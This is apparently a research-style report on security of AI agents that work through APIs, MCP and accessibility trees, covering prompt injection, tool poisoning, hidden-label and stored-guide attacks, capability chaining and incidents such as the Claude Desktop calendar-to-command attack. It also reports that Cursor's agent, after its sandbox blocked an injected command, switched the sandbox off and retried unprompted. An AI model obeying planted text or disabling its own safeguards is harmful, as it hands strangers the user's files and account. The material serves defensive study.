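# Security of AI agents that operate several applications on one computer without seeing the screen

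## What the planner, the executors and the host each do

An AI agent is a language model connected to other software, so that the text it produces can trigger actions such as sending an email or deleting a file. Many agents run on a person's own computer and operate several applications there in turn. Some work from screenshots and move the pointer much as a person would. A non-visual agent instead exchanges text or structured data with each application. Its security depends on what text reaches the model and on what the surrounding software has permission to do with the model's output.

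The planner is the central language model, which turns the user's request into steps and decides which application handles each one. An executor carries out a step, either inside one application or on the computer itself, and may be plain code or a second language model. The host is the computer and the user account on which the agent and its applications run. The planner only produces text, so an executor makes any change to a file or mailbox, with whatever permissions that executor has.

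### One request from start to finish

Suppose a user asks her agent to sort out tomorrow's meetings. The agent can read her calendar, read and send mail, read and write files, and run commands. It has no permission to change the calendar, so to move a meeting it must email the organiser.

An ordinary program, often called the "host", passes information between the user and the planner and runs the tools. This report calls it the "agent program" to avoid confusion with the computer. In *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, Li and Gao (2025) examined four of these programs: Cursor, Windsurf, Cline and Claude Desktop. The agent program sends the planner standing instructions from the program's maker, a list of available tools with a description of each, and the conversation so far. The planner replies with the name of a tool and the values to give it. The agent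 program runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything again. This repeats until the planner has an answer for the user and no more tools to call. In all four programs the model is an outside service, so everything the planner reads also leaves the computer.

In the example, the planner first requests tomorrow's calendar entries. Such a call is a short piece of structured text. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to tools, and the example call in the Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement of its July release contains little more than a tool's name, "search", and one value, "otters". The calendar returns two entries for ten o'clock, a budget review that a colleague organised and a call with a supplier. The planner then revises its plan to resolve the clash. It requests recent mail from the supplier and receives the full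 text of a message offering two o'clock instead. It looks up the user's notes on the budget, concludes that she has to attend the review, has the mail executor accept the supplier's offer, and reports to the user.

By that point, the supplier's message was in the same text as the user's request, and the planner used all of that text to choose its last call. The request left most details open, including which meeting should take priority, so the planner decided that itself.

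The same text can also carry information from one call to the next. The July 2026 version of MCP keeps no session, so a server that has to keep track of something, such as an open browser page, returns an identifier that the planner must copy into its next call. Model Context Protocol guidance on tools advises servers with a login to check the caller's permission on every call and not to accept the identifier as proof of permission.

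A human may be able to overrule the planner's choice of tool. The July release of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification (2026) recommends that a human should always be able to refuse a call. The four programs that Li and Gao examined ask for confirmation by default but also offer an automatic mode that skips it. MCP cannot prevent this because, according to the specification, the protocol cannot enforce its own security principles.

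### Four ways to reach an application

An application programming interface, or API, is a set of functions that a developer has opened to other programs. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *API Agents vs. GUI Agents*, give the example of scheduling a one-hour meeting in Google Calendar. An agent with the right function and login creates the event in a single call, while an agent that works through the web page has to navigate to the day, fill in the fields and press the buttons. The function returns structured data or an error. The call uses the authority the user granted for that service, and the service can secure each function separately, so an agent can be allowed to read a calendar but not write to it. The drawback is that the agent can do only what the developer chose to expose.

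A command line has no such menu. The planner writes a command, and the operating system runs it and returns the printed output as text, with a number that indicates success or failure. The command normally runs with the user's own permissions. Li and Gao point out that desktop assistants inherit the privileges of whoever installed them, including access to local files, the network and operating-system services. If a user denies an agent permission to change her calendar but grants it the command line, the agent may still be able to make many of the changes she meant to prevent, if the calendar program keeps its data or its login where her account can reach them.

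An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent in MCP's standard form. Each tool has a name, a plain-language description and a schema that formally defines the values the tool accepts. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's development kits, four times as many as earlier in the year, though downloads are only a rough guide to how many people use it. A tool's result can contain text, structured data, links, sound or images, so an agent using MCP stays non-visual only as long as no tool returns a screenshot. When a tool fails, the result includes an error flag and an explanation, so the planner can correct the values and try again.

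Where a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server runs determines whose authority its tools use. Under the protocol's authorization rules, which are optional, an agent program connecting to a remote server presents an access token on behalf of the data's owner. The token's scopes define what it permits. Anthropic's own product connects to remote servers from Anthropic's infrastructure, so limits on the user's computer do not affect that traffic.

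A local server is a program that the agent program starts on the host, and it takes any keys it needs from its environment. The Model Context Protocol guide to local servers uses a file server as its example. The user gives this server a list of folders, but the process runs with her full account permissions, so the operating system would let it perform any file operation that she could. Restricting it to the listed folders depends entirely on the server's own code.

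The accessibility tree is the text description of windows and controls that an operating system or browser provides for screen readers. On Windows, it gives each control's type, label, place in the hierarchy and whether it is active. The planner picks a control from this description, and an executor clicks it or types into it. The executor can do whatever the logged-in user could do by hand in that window, and the same permission covers opening a message and deleting it. Zhang and colleagues consider this broad access a security weakness of agents that work through the interface. They group agents that read the tree with agents that read screenshots, which makes sense given how both act. But the input to a tree reader is closer to that of an agent that calls functions, since neither receives an image.

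Real agents combine function calls with actions in the user interface. In *AXIS*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built an agent for Microsoft Word that uses the interface only where no function exists. Over 50 tasks, it still made 48 interface actions and 39 function calls. Restricting such an agent's functions does not restrict what it can do through the application's buttons.

### One planner directing several executors

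*UFO2* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a research system for Windows, built largely at Microsoft. A central HostAgent takes the user's request, and several AppAgents do the work, each in one application such as Excel or Outlook. The HostAgent breaks the request into subtasks and orders them so that each comes after any whose results it needs. It starts any application that isn't already running and hands each subtask to the matching AppAgent.

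An AppAgent then runs a smaller loop in which it observes the application, reasons about the next operation and acts, calling a function if it has one and clicking otherwise. It stops when it succeeds or hits a failure it cannot recover from, and it pauses to ask the user before any action that matches a configurable description of risk. The HostAgent is the planner, and the AppAgents are executors that also use a language model. *UFO3* (2025) extends the same split between coordination and execution to several devices.

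For a task involving tomorrow's meetings, one AppAgent would handle the calendar and another the mail. They would share their findings through a "blackboard", Zhang and colleagues' term for a record that every AppAgent can read and that agents can add to but not erase.

UFO2's HostAgent and AppAgents take screenshots and combine them with accessibility data, so only the system's division of work applies to agents that never see the screen.

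That division also does little to limit each agent's authority. UFO2 runs its applications in a separate desktop window with its own mouse and keyboard input, which the paper likens to a sandboxed workspace. The window keeps a faulty AppAgent from taking over the user's pointer. But programs inside it inherit the user's identity, credentials, settings and network access, so the mail AppAgent uses the same account and can reach the same files as the spreadsheet AppAgent. If one AppAgent copies a sentence from an email onto the blackboard, all the others can read it.

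### An agent without a screen and a user without a window

Whether an agent receives screen images doesn't determine whether the user can watch it work. An agent that works from the accessibility tree on the main desktop receives only text, but the user can see every click. UFO2, by contrast, takes screenshots of its own desktop window, which the user can minimise and then see nothing.

Agents that call functions often run with neither screen images for the planner nor a window for the user to watch. The planner can therefore find out less about the state of an application, and the user has less chance to notice a wrong step and stop it. Zhang and colleagues observe that users of these agents typically see the final outcome without knowing which functions the agent called. An agent program can partly make up for this by displaying each tool's name, values and result. The programs in Li and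 Gao's study can do this, but they can also collapse the details out of sight.

### Four security terms

Outside text is any text the agent reads that the user did not write as an instruction, such as an email, a web page or a tool's reply. Prompt injection occurs when outside text makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. For example, it would be a prompt injection if the supplier's message contained a line asking for a copy of the budget file and the planner had the file sent. An agent program can put markers around the message to separate it from the user's request, but the model processes those markers as more input and may still follow the instructions in the message.

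A confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks it. In the case just described, the supplier has no access to the user's files, but the user's agent does, and it would use that access for the supplier without exceeding its permissions. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* uses the term for a narrower case, in which an attacker exploits the user's earlier consent to a proxy server to gain access to her account with another service. Schneider's *Why MCP security is different* traces the problem to the fact that MCP does not inherently give a server the identity of the user who started a request. On a computer with one user, that identity is always the same, so the server would need to know whose words led to the request.

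Privilege separation means dividing a program into parts that each hold only the authority they need for their work. A mail agent, for example, might read incoming messages in one part and send messages from another, with neither part able to do the other's job. An attacker who takes control of the reading part then gets only some of the agent's authority.

A sandbox is a set of limits that the operating system enforces on what a process can read, write, run or contact. The limits apply even when the code inside is hostile, provided the operating system itself is sound. Model Context Protocol security guidance advises agent programs to start local servers in a sandbox with minimal privileges and to let the user grant more when a task needs them. Without a sandbox or similar enforcement, privilege separation on a single user account depends on each part behaving as its author intended.

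### Where harm can come from

The attacker who needs the least access is a hostile sender. This person has no account on the host and no password, and can only put text where the agent will read it, such as in an email or a meeting invitation. The sender cannot call a tool directly and must get the planner to call it.

A hostile tool supplier is in a better position to attack because the user has already installed one of its tools. Li and Gao assume an attacker who controls only the descriptions of their own tools, while the model, the agent program and all other servers are trustworthy. Even this attacker can get text to the planner, because the agent program passes it tool descriptions along with the user's request. A supplier whose server runs locally can also put hostile code in the package itself. That code runs with the same privileges as the agent program, so the attack can succeed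 even if the planner makes no mistakes.

An agent can also cause harm without an attacker, by making a mistake or exceeding its task. Zhang and colleagues list deleting critical files, closing an application before the user has saved their work, and switching on a webcam without consent. In the meetings example, the planner might decide to move the budget review and write to everyone invited, or it might empty a folder of old agendas that nobody had mentioned. This could happen even if every message it read was genuine and every tool worked as described, so a filter that looks for hostile text would not catch it.

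Someone who already controls the user's account or the operating system is a separate problem, because they can read the files and send the mail without going through the agent.

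## Where an attacker's text or code gets in

A hostile sender or tool supplier can attack an agent through five places: the content that applications return, the names and descriptions of tools, the labels and hidden elements of the accessibility tree, the notes an agent stores between tasks, and flaws in the agent program's own code. Hostile text works only through the planner, but a flaw in the code can give an attacker control of the user's account without the planner doing anything.

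### Content that an application returns

Almost anyone can put text into the applications an agent reads from. A stranger needs only an address to send an email or a calendar invitation, and many people can edit a shared note, post a product review or write in a public chat channel. The planner reads the text partway through a task, when a tool returns it. Usually the user has asked about that text, so the agent program can't leave it out. Only its place in the conversation and any markers the agent program puts around it separate it from the user's instructions.

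*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often such text diverts an agent in a web browser. The benchmark used copies of six websites, including Gmail and Google Calendar, with persuasive text planted in fields that an outsider could plausibly edit. The agent received an ordinary request, such as reporting the details of an event, and in the main test it read only the accessibility tree. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked a link or button in the planted text, which took it to the attacker's site. Each of six models faced 630 combinations of task and text. The agent clicked in about 25% of the 3,780 runs, with GPT-5 lowest at 13% and DeepSeek-R1 highest at 43%. A click puts the agent on a site where the attacker writes everything it reads, though nothing has been stolen yet.

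Small changes to the text had a large effect on these figures. On one email task with matched texts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet clicked in 46% of runs when the planted element was a button and in 6% when it was a hyperlink. For one calendar task, the researchers reworded the texts to mention the event the user had asked about, and successful attacks across the six models rose from 7 of 210 runs to 39. A sender can often guess what the user will ask about, since people tend to ask their agents for the same few things. An attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that achieve the attacker's goal in a test, therefore applies only to the texts tested. An attacker who can keep revising the text may do better. An attack on Claude Desktop Extensions, described in the next section, also got in through a calendar entry.

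### Tool names and descriptions

The planner receives a supplier's tool descriptions even in tasks that never use the tools. A supplier can put an unrelated instruction to the planner in one of these descriptions, an attack that security researchers call tool poisoning.

A poisoned tool description can be harder to distinguish from legitimate instructions than a hostile email. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how an agent program adds tool names and descriptions to the system prompt, which holds the standing instructions from the program's maker. Developers generally train models to follow this prompt closely, so a model may follow a tool supplier's sentence there as readily as the user's request.

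MSB tests agents against a malicious supplier who controls a server and every tool on it. It includes 304 working tools from 25 public servers, 65 ordinary tasks written for them, and 405 hostile versions of the tools. The benchmark actually runs these tools. The agent can also read files and run commands, so after each attack MSB checks the agent's workspace for effects such as changes to sensitive data. The tasks, hostile tools and six attacker goals combine into 2,000 test cases.

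In MSB's tests of ten models against twelve types of attack, 40% of attacks succeeded on average. An instruction in a tool's description worked in 20% of cases, and a tool reply that pretended to come from the user worked in 46%. The rates varied widely between models. GPT-5 followed the instruction in the description 49% of the time and the fake user message 0.3% of the time. For GPT-4o-mini, the figures were 3% and 92%. Gemini 2.5 Flash was closer to GPT-5, at 52% and 8%. GPT-5's resistance to orders in a tool's reply therefore did not extend to orders in tool descriptions. This may be because the descriptions are in the system prompt, although MSB did not test that explanation.

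In the most successful attack, the hostile tool's schema listed a value the tool didn't need, and the planner filled it in without being given a hidden instruction. The example in MSB is the name of the language model, which isn't really secret. Agents gave away the value in 77% of cases, and GPT-5 did so in 99%. Imitating a trusted tool's name was much less effective, working in 15% of cases when combined with a fake error message.

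Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable, because carrying out an attack also takes skill with tools. DeepSeek-V3.1 fits this conclusion, since it completed the most user tasks and attacks on it succeeded most often (61%). GPT-5 fits it badly, because it completed almost as many user tasks (84%), yet attacks on it succeeded less often than average. In TRAP, GPT-5 was both the best at its tasks and the hardest to divert. A weak model can also look secure because it often fails at the attacker's tasks as well as the user's. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest attack success rate in MSB but completed only about a third of the user's tasks.

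Vetting a tool's description before installation is not enough, because a tool with an accurate description can still return a malicious reply. Zhang and colleagues also tried a classifier meant to detect risky behaviour in the exchange between agent and tools. It lowered the average attack success rate from 40% to 29%, but it also lowered the share of user tasks completed from 57% to 49%.

### Labels and elements that a person does not see

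An accessibility tree contains text that never appears on the screen, often for good reason. A button that shows only a picture of a bin needs a label such as "Delete", or a blind user can't tell what it does. The author of an application or web page writes these labels and can also add elements that are never displayed. Whenever the planner reads the window, it receives this hidden text mixed in with the visible text and in the same form. A person watching the screen can't see the hidden text.

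This gap played a part in a flaw in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent and browser. In October 2026, Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* described how the firm Forever Security exploited the flaw. A web page hid a command for the agent behind a button labelled "Start setup". The agent read the command and asked to run it, and the developer approved with one press of Enter. Cursor's sandbox blocked the command. The agent then switched the sandbox off and tried again, although nothing on the page told it to.

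In the test, the command only opened Calculator, but a real attacker could have launched any program with the developer's full privileges. The developer could have refused, but she had just seen a setup button, so a request to run a command would have looked like the obvious next step. The attack's success depended on the model, and it did not work every time. Cursor fixed the flaw on 1 October, three weeks after Forever Security reported it.

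The same research found that a page could falsify the information the agent receives about it. In GitHub Copilot's built-in browser, a page could set the address shown for it. A fake sign-in form then appeared under GitHub's real address, and the agent's list of open tabs also gave that address for the page. GitHub has fixed this.

Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues (2026), in *Not an A11y*, tested whether attackers could manipulate agents on Samsung Android phones through accessibility data. They ran two agent frameworks, MobileRun and Mobile-Use, each with two openly available models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6 35B. They gave the agent a harmless request, such as summarising a grocery list. In most variants, they planted an instruction to open the phone's settings, find the build number and include it in the answer, and they counted the attack as successful only if the agent revealed the number.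 In one variant, a test application displayed ordinary text on the screen and put the instruction in an element that existed only in the accessibility tree.

| Where the text was | MobileRun, Gemma | MobileRun, Qwen | Mobile-Use, Gemma | Mobile-Use, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | 80% | 25% | 80% | 0% |
| Overlay in the same application | 75% | 20% | 60% | 0% |
| Overlay from another application | 50% | 5% | 60% | 0% |
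| Hidden element | 95% | 65% | 80% | 40% |
| Web page | 95% | 60% | 100% | 80% |
| Calendar event | 70% | 60% | 60% | 0% |
| Note | 90% | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Contact | 85% | 65% | 60% | 0% |
| Stored guide | 100% | 100% | not tested | not tested |

Each MobileRun figure covers 20 runs, except those for the stored guide, which cover 10 runs per model. Each Mobile-Use figure covers five runs, so one run changes it by 20 percentage points. The researchers also could not rule out that leftovers from one run, such as recent searches, affected the next. The figures are good evidence that hidden text can steer an agent, but they are too imprecise for an exact ranking of the entry points. Rates on desktop computers could also differ.

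In MobileRun, Qwen followed the hidden element in 65% of runs, compared with 25% or fewer for the notification and the overlays, although all of them used much the same wording. Being hidden may not be why it was more effective, because the user's requests also differed. The user had asked the agent to summarise the application that contained the hidden text, while an overlay interrupted some other task.

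Qwen in Mobile-Use resisted most of the attacks, but the hidden element worked in two of five runs. In two more, the agent started to follow the instruction but did not finish. An attack success rate leaves out these partial cases, though starting might have been enough if the attacker had wanted the agent to delete a file rather than report a number.

### Whether a screenshot would help

Adding screenshots did not protect MobileRun from an instruction that was hidden from people but present in the accessibility tree. Deivasigamani and colleagues ran the agent with and without screenshots, and the hidden instruction succeeded in 16 of 20 runs each way, even though it did not appear in the screenshots.

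Screenshots seemed to help against notifications and overlays, where successful attacks fell from 33 of 60 runs to 18. This seems odd because the attacker's text was on the screen anyway. Most of the drop came from Gemma in the MobileRun mode with separate managing and executing models, so it may not carry over to other agents.

Korgul and colleagues made a similar comparison with Gemini 2.5 Flash on their copy of Google Calendar. Attacks succeeded in 9 of 104 runs (8.7%) with the accessibility tree alone and in 11 of 105 (10.5%) with a screenshot added. The difference is not significant. By a standard calculation, these counts are compatible with screenshots lowering the attack success rate by about 6 percentage points or raising it by about 10. A test of this size could therefore easily miss it if screenshots stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. The results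 do make a very large increase unlikely, for instance to 30%.

The test has two further limitations. The agent completed the user's own task in only 12.5% of runs with the tree and 8.6% with the screenshot, so it struggled with the calendar in either case. The planted text was in an event field that the page displayed, so the screenshot repeated what the tree already contained, and the result does not apply to hidden text.

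Software outside the model could make the comparison instead. Deivasigamani and colleagues suggest flagging text that is in the accessibility tree but not on the screen, though they have not tested this. Such a check might have caught the command behind the "Start setup" button. It would also flag the legitimate label on every picture button, and it would miss any hostile text that the application displays on the screen. Screenshots also let attackers put instructions inside images. TRAP supports such attacks, but Korgul and colleagues tested only text.

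### Notes and guides the agent stores

Many agents save text from one task for use in another, such as a user's preferences, a summary of an earlier conversation or directions for operating an application. Anyone who can edit the files where this text is stored can add to the planner's input. A hostile sender can do the same if the agent copies a sentence from an email into its notes. The planner reads the stored sentence in a later task, when the email may no longer be in the conversation. Unless the agent program has recorded where the sentence came from, it looks like one of the agent's own notes.

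MobileRun keeps guides to individual applications, called AppCards, which its managing model consults while it plans. Deivasigamani and colleagues added unauthorised steps to the guide for Gmail and then asked the agent to read the latest email. The attack succeeded in all 20 runs, with both models and with or without screenshots, the highest success rate of any entry point in the study. This is not very surprising, because the guides are there to tell the agent what to do, and the planted steps were written in the same style as the real ones.

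The researchers changed the guide themselves, though, so the test measures how much damage a poisoned guide can do but not how easily an outsider could poison one. An attacker would need access to the user's files, control of a source the user copies guides from, or an agent that writes outside text into its own guides. Saved transcripts carry a similar risk if an attacker can forge one, as a later section describes for command-line agents.

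### Flaws in the agent program's own code

If the agent program unsafely handles the planner's input, the planner's output or the tools, an attacker may be able to run commands without manipulating the planner. The attacker might control a file name, a web address or the contents of a project that the user downloads. These may never reach the planner, in which case only correct code protects the user.

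*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026; not the group that built MSB) audits the source code of OpenClaw, an agent that people install on their own computers and that can use the command line, files, browser, stored credentials and messaging applications. The paper mentions similar agents, such as Nanobot, but examines only OpenClaw. The audit covers the parts that build the prompt, parse the model's reply, dispatch tool calls, load add-on skills, write to memory, connect to the network and check permissions. All of these run with the user's full privileges, so a fault in one is not contained by the others.

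OpenClaw's maintainers published 602 security advisories between 31 January and 15 May 2026, and the auditors recovered the faulty code for 446 of them. They counted 12 critical flaws and 134 of high severity. The largest group, 77 flaws, let someone bypass a permission check. Another 31 allowed a file path to lead outside its intended folder, and 30 allowed input to run as a command. In one case, OpenClaw copied a working folder's name into the system prompt, so anyone who could name the folder could insert text into the planner's standing instructions. The high total partly reflects how many people were looking for flaws and how openly the maintainers reported them, so it does not prove that OpenClaw is less secure than other agents.

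The auditors also wrote rules to help two existing code scanners, Semgrep and CodeQL, recognise these flaws. They tested the rules on 217 advisories they had not used in writing them. Compared with the scanners' standard rules, the new rules raised the share of flaws found from 22% to 67% for Semgrep and from 14% to 75% for CodeQL. The test was generous, though, because a flaw counted as found if the scanner flagged anything in a file that the maintainers later changed to fix it. On the current OpenClaw code, the two scanners produced 3,473 and 3,756 warnings, and only 6 of the 50 that the auditors checked by hand were correct. With that many false alarms, the scanners could have flagged some of the files in the test by chance.

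Cursor has had flaws of this kind too, including one on Windows described in The Hacker News' *Cursor Flaw Lets Malicious Cloned Repositories Trigger Windows Code Execution* (2026). When a user opened a project, Cursor looked for the version-control program Git in several places, including the project folder. If the project contained an attacker's program named git.exe, Cursor ran it with the user's privileges and without the user's approval. No model was involved. The security firm Mindgard reported the flaw in December 2025 and last confirmed it in April 2026, in version 3.2.16.

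Cursor's command-line agent had another flaw, in a feature that gives the agent its own copy of a project to keep it away from the developer's working files. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification*, the feature took a setup command from a file in the project and ran it before asking the user whether she trusted the project. It ran the command outside the sandbox, even if she had turned the sandbox on. Manifold Security reported the flaw in July 2026, and within three days Cursor changed the feature to run the command only after the user said she trusted the project. Manifold said in August that the command still ran outside the sandbox.

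Makers of these programs often disclaim responsibility for what happens after a developer chooses to trust a project. Forever Security also found that a web page stored in a project could read files across the whole disk in Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop once the developer clicked a link the assistant offered. Anthropic and Microsoft declined its reports because the developer had already chosen to trust the project. Gal Weizman, who wrote up the research, told Help Net Security that an agent is unusable in an untrusted project, so everyone clicks "Trust" and asking protects nobody.

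### The dispute over MCP's local transport

A similar disagreement concerns how MCP starts local servers. The agent program exchanges messages with a local server through the server's standard input and output (STDIO). Each server's configuration includes the command that launches it, and the official MCP software runs that command.

The security firm OX Security considers this a basic flaw in MCP. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* reported in 2026 that the firm's researchers found the software would run any operating-system command in that position, even if no MCP server started as a result. The researchers say they ran commands on six live services belonging to companies with paying customers. Anthropic called the behaviour expected and did not accept it as a vulnerability, because the user has to approve the change to the configuration file. It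 later advised caution with STDIO and said developers are responsible for securing their own code. OX Security replied that tens of thousands of developers can't each be expected to discover and fix the same problem.

The central question in the disagreement is who can write the command. Software that launches other programs has to run the commands it receives. If only the computer's owner can edit the configuration, she gains no power she didn't already have. The danger arises when someone else can supply the command. OX Security first found the problem in GPT Researcher, a research tool that let its users enter a launch command, which then ran on the server hosting the tool.

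On a personal computer, the command can come from the agent, which an attacker can influence. The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Fixed Flaw Allowing Attackers to Run Commands* (2025) describes an attack that began with a message in a public Slack channel. A user asked Cursor's agent to summarise her messages, and the attacker's message led the agent to add a new server to Cursor's MCP configuration. Cursor launched new entries immediately, so the attacker's command ran before the user could reject the edit. Cursor fixed this in July 2025. Anthropic's argument holds only if the agent program waits for the user's answer before it launches anything.

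Asking the user for approval before code runs can still be a poor safeguard. For tests in January 2026, the security firm Proofpoint made links that install an MCP server in Cursor. Infosecurity Magazine's *'CursorJack' Attack Path Exposes Code Execution Risk in AI Development Environment* reports that one click and one approval could be enough to run an attacker's command with the user's privileges. Proofpoint found no way to run the command without the user's approval, but the installation window looked the same for a trusted supplier and an unknown one.

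## How one application becomes a way into another

A calendar tool that only returns appointments can do little damage. A tool that runs commands is fairly safe as long as the commands come from the user's requests. An agent with both tools is more dangerous than an agent with only one, because strangers can put text in the calendar and the planner that reads it can run commands. Acharya and Gupta (2026), in *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents*, call this "capability chaining". Their example is a tool that reads files and a tool that sends email, which together can deliver a private file to an attacker even though neither tool is malicious.

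The planner connects the applications because everything it reads goes into the same text, its context. Any sentence in that context can influence the planner's next call to any tool. A line in a calendar event can therefore determine a command, even though the calendar service has no link to the command line.

None of the applications has enough information to detect this. In the meetings example, the calendar service gets a normal request for tomorrow's entries, with a valid login. The mail service gets a normal request to send a message, from an agent that has permission to do so. If a calendar event caused the message, neither service has a record of that. Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025), in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, point out that engineers used to review the connection when they joined two systems, but that with MCP, users connect the systems themselves and nothing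 checks or traces the data that passes between them.

Private information can also cross between applications without an attacker. By the time the planner writes to the supplier, it has read the user's notes on the budget. If it explains why she has to move the call, it may reveal something from those notes.

### Counting the routes

A route is a path by which outside text from one source can influence one harmful action. The agent in the example has two sources of outside text, the calendar and the mail. Three of its actions could do harm: sending mail, writing a file and running a command. The planner can connect either source to any of these actions, so there are 2 × 3 = 6 routes. Only the route from incoming mail to outgoing mail stays inside one application, and the other five cross between applications.

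In general, the number of routes is the number of sources multiplied by the number of harmful actions. The count of six assumes that the user wrote all her files herself. If she also saves attachments from other people, her files become a third source and add a route to each of the three harmful actions. If she lets the agent change her calendar, that is a fourth action, which adds a route from every source.

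| Agent | Sources | Harmful actions | Routes | Routes that cross applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 2 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Files also contain outside text | 3 | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| Agent can also change the calendar | 2 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Both | 3 | 4 | 12 | 9 |

Acharya and Gupta cite a study by Stein of about 177,000 published MCP tools, in which the share that can change something outside the agent rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. The figures cover published tools, so they don't show how many routes between applications a typical computer has. But someone who adds a few tools today is more likely than in 2024 to add one that can take harmful actions.

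The count describes an agent with no added defences. It does not measure how often an attack along a route would succeed, and some routes are more serious than others. A command can also write a file or, on many computers, send data over the network. Removing the agent's file-writing tool would reduce the count by two, but an attacker who could get the planner to run a command could still write files. The count also leaves out attacks in stages, such as those that pass through an agent's stored notes.

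### The calendar attack on Claude Desktop Extensions

In February 2026, the security firm LayerX showed in *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* that an attack could get from a calendar to the command line through Claude Desktop, Anthropic's application for personal computers. Claude Desktop's extensions are MCP servers that users install with one click from Anthropic's marketplace. Unlike browser extensions, they run without a sandbox and can do whatever the user's account can do.

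The attack had four steps:

1. The attacker's text was in a Google Calendar event called "Task Management". It told the reader to download code from an online repository into a folder and then run the "make file" that came with it. A make file is a list of commands for building a program, so whoever controls the repository chooses the commands.
2. The user asked Claude to check her latest calendar events and "take care of it" for her. She did not mention code or commands.
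3. Claude read the event through its calendar connection and treated the text as the work she wanted done. For this it chose Desktop Commander, an extension that can run commands on the computer.
4. Desktop Commander downloaded the code and ran it. The attacker's program now had the user's permissions, and no confirmation request had appeared.

LayerX used no hidden text or disguised wording. The vague request helped the attack because the planner had to infer what "it" meant, and the event supplied an answer. LayerX says the attack works reliably but gives no success rate.

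LayerX rated the flaw 10 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard severity scale, and said it affected more than 10,000 active users and 50 extensions. Anthropic declined to fix it. A spokesperson replied in Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix* that the user must have installed the tools intentionally and "granted permission to run them without prompts". Anthropic's fuller statement, in CSO Online's *Anthropic's DXT poses "critical RCE vulnerability" by running with full system privileges* (2026), adds that the user's configuration and the computer's existing controls define the security boundary.

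The top score of 10 overstates the danger to a typical user. Geordie AI's *Claude Desktop Extensions RCE Vulnerability* points out that Claude Desktop cannot run code as first installed. The user has to turn on the calendar connection, install a separate tool that runs commands, and then ask Claude to act on her calendar events. An attacker could exploit Log4Shell, an earlier flaw that also scored 10, without the victim doing anything. Geordie AI, itself a security vendor, scores the calendar flaw between 7.6 and 8.0, which is still high. LayerX gives a figure of 10,000 users, but it is unclear how many had this combination of tools.

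LayerX reported that no confirmation prompt appeared. Anthropic says this was because the user had already allowed the tools to run without one. If so, the attack depended on a setting that LayerX didn't mention.

But Anthropic's reply doesn't deal with the main problem. The user allowed Claude to read her calendar and run commands, but she never agreed to let anyone who could write in her calendar choose those commands. Anthropic advises users to be as careful with MCP servers as with other third-party software, which helps against a malicious server. In this attack, both tools were legitimate and worked as intended, so vetting each one would have found nothing wrong.

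Sources also disagree about whether Anthropic could have done more without making the product less useful. The Decoder's *AI agents face an uncomfortable truth* reports that, according to LayerX, Anthropic reasoned that a fix would limit Claude's freedom to combine tools. Geordie AI likewise argues that the available fixes would either break useful features or require solving prompt injection. But Rock Lambros, who runs the security firm RockCyber, told CSO Online that Anthropic had already built sandboxing for Claude Code, its coding agent. Sandboxing, which a later section covers, would not have stopped Claude from following the event, but it could have limited what the downloaded program reached. Anthropic could therefore have prevented at least part of the harm while still letting Claude combine tools.

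Roy Paz of LayerX also told CSO Online that Microsoft's Copilot, OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet ask for permission before they go beyond the user's explicit instruction. If his account of his own tests is accurate, other companies had included a check that Claude Desktop lacked in this setup.

The harm from a hostile calendar entry depends on what else the agent can do. Security Boulevard's *Flaw in Anthropic Claude Extensions Can Lead to RCE in Google Calendar* recounts that, a month before LayerX's report, the security firm Miggo described how calendar invitations could make Google's Gemini leak private data. Both attacks started from the calendar, but the agent LayerX targeted also had a tool for running commands, so the attacker could take over the user's account on the computer.

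### One ChatGPT app acting through another

The same problem exists on an online platform where the operator supplies the agent and approves the applications. In *Confused ChatGPT*, Wang, Jha and Lin (2026) studied ChatGPT Apps, third-party services such as hotel search that work inside a ChatGPT conversation. OpenAI launched them in October 2025, and its catalogue had 888 by early May 2026. The user and all the apps in a conversation share one context.

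The attacker in the study is the developer of a seemingly useful app that the user has connected. This app can't call another app's tools, because only the model can do that. The model is therefore the confused deputy, and the second app is a victim that carries out what looks like a normal request.

The malicious app reaches the model through sendFollowUpMessage, a function that lets any app post a message into the conversation for the model to act on. Wang and colleagues found the function in 75 of the 888 apps, and the uses they checked were harmless, such as asking the model to summarise results. They also found that it accepted two settings missing from OpenAI's documentation. One gives the app's message the rank of a system instruction, which the model is supposed to follow over the user's words. The other hides the message from the user. No third-party app in their survey used either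 setting, and the basic attack works without them.

For the demonstration, the researchers wrote a malicious app that finds tourist attractions and a harmless one that finds hotels. When the user asks the first app for viewpoints in Tokyo, it returns a genuine list but also posts a message to the model, claiming that the user is really going to Osaka and that later hotel searches should be for that city. When the user then asks for hotels, the model sends "Osaka" to the hotel app, which works correctly and so returns hotels in Osaka instead of Tokyo. The user will probably blame the hotel app or assume that ChatGPT made a mistake. In a second version, the malicious app's message instructs the model to call the hotel app immediately, and the model does so although the user hasn't asked for a hotel.

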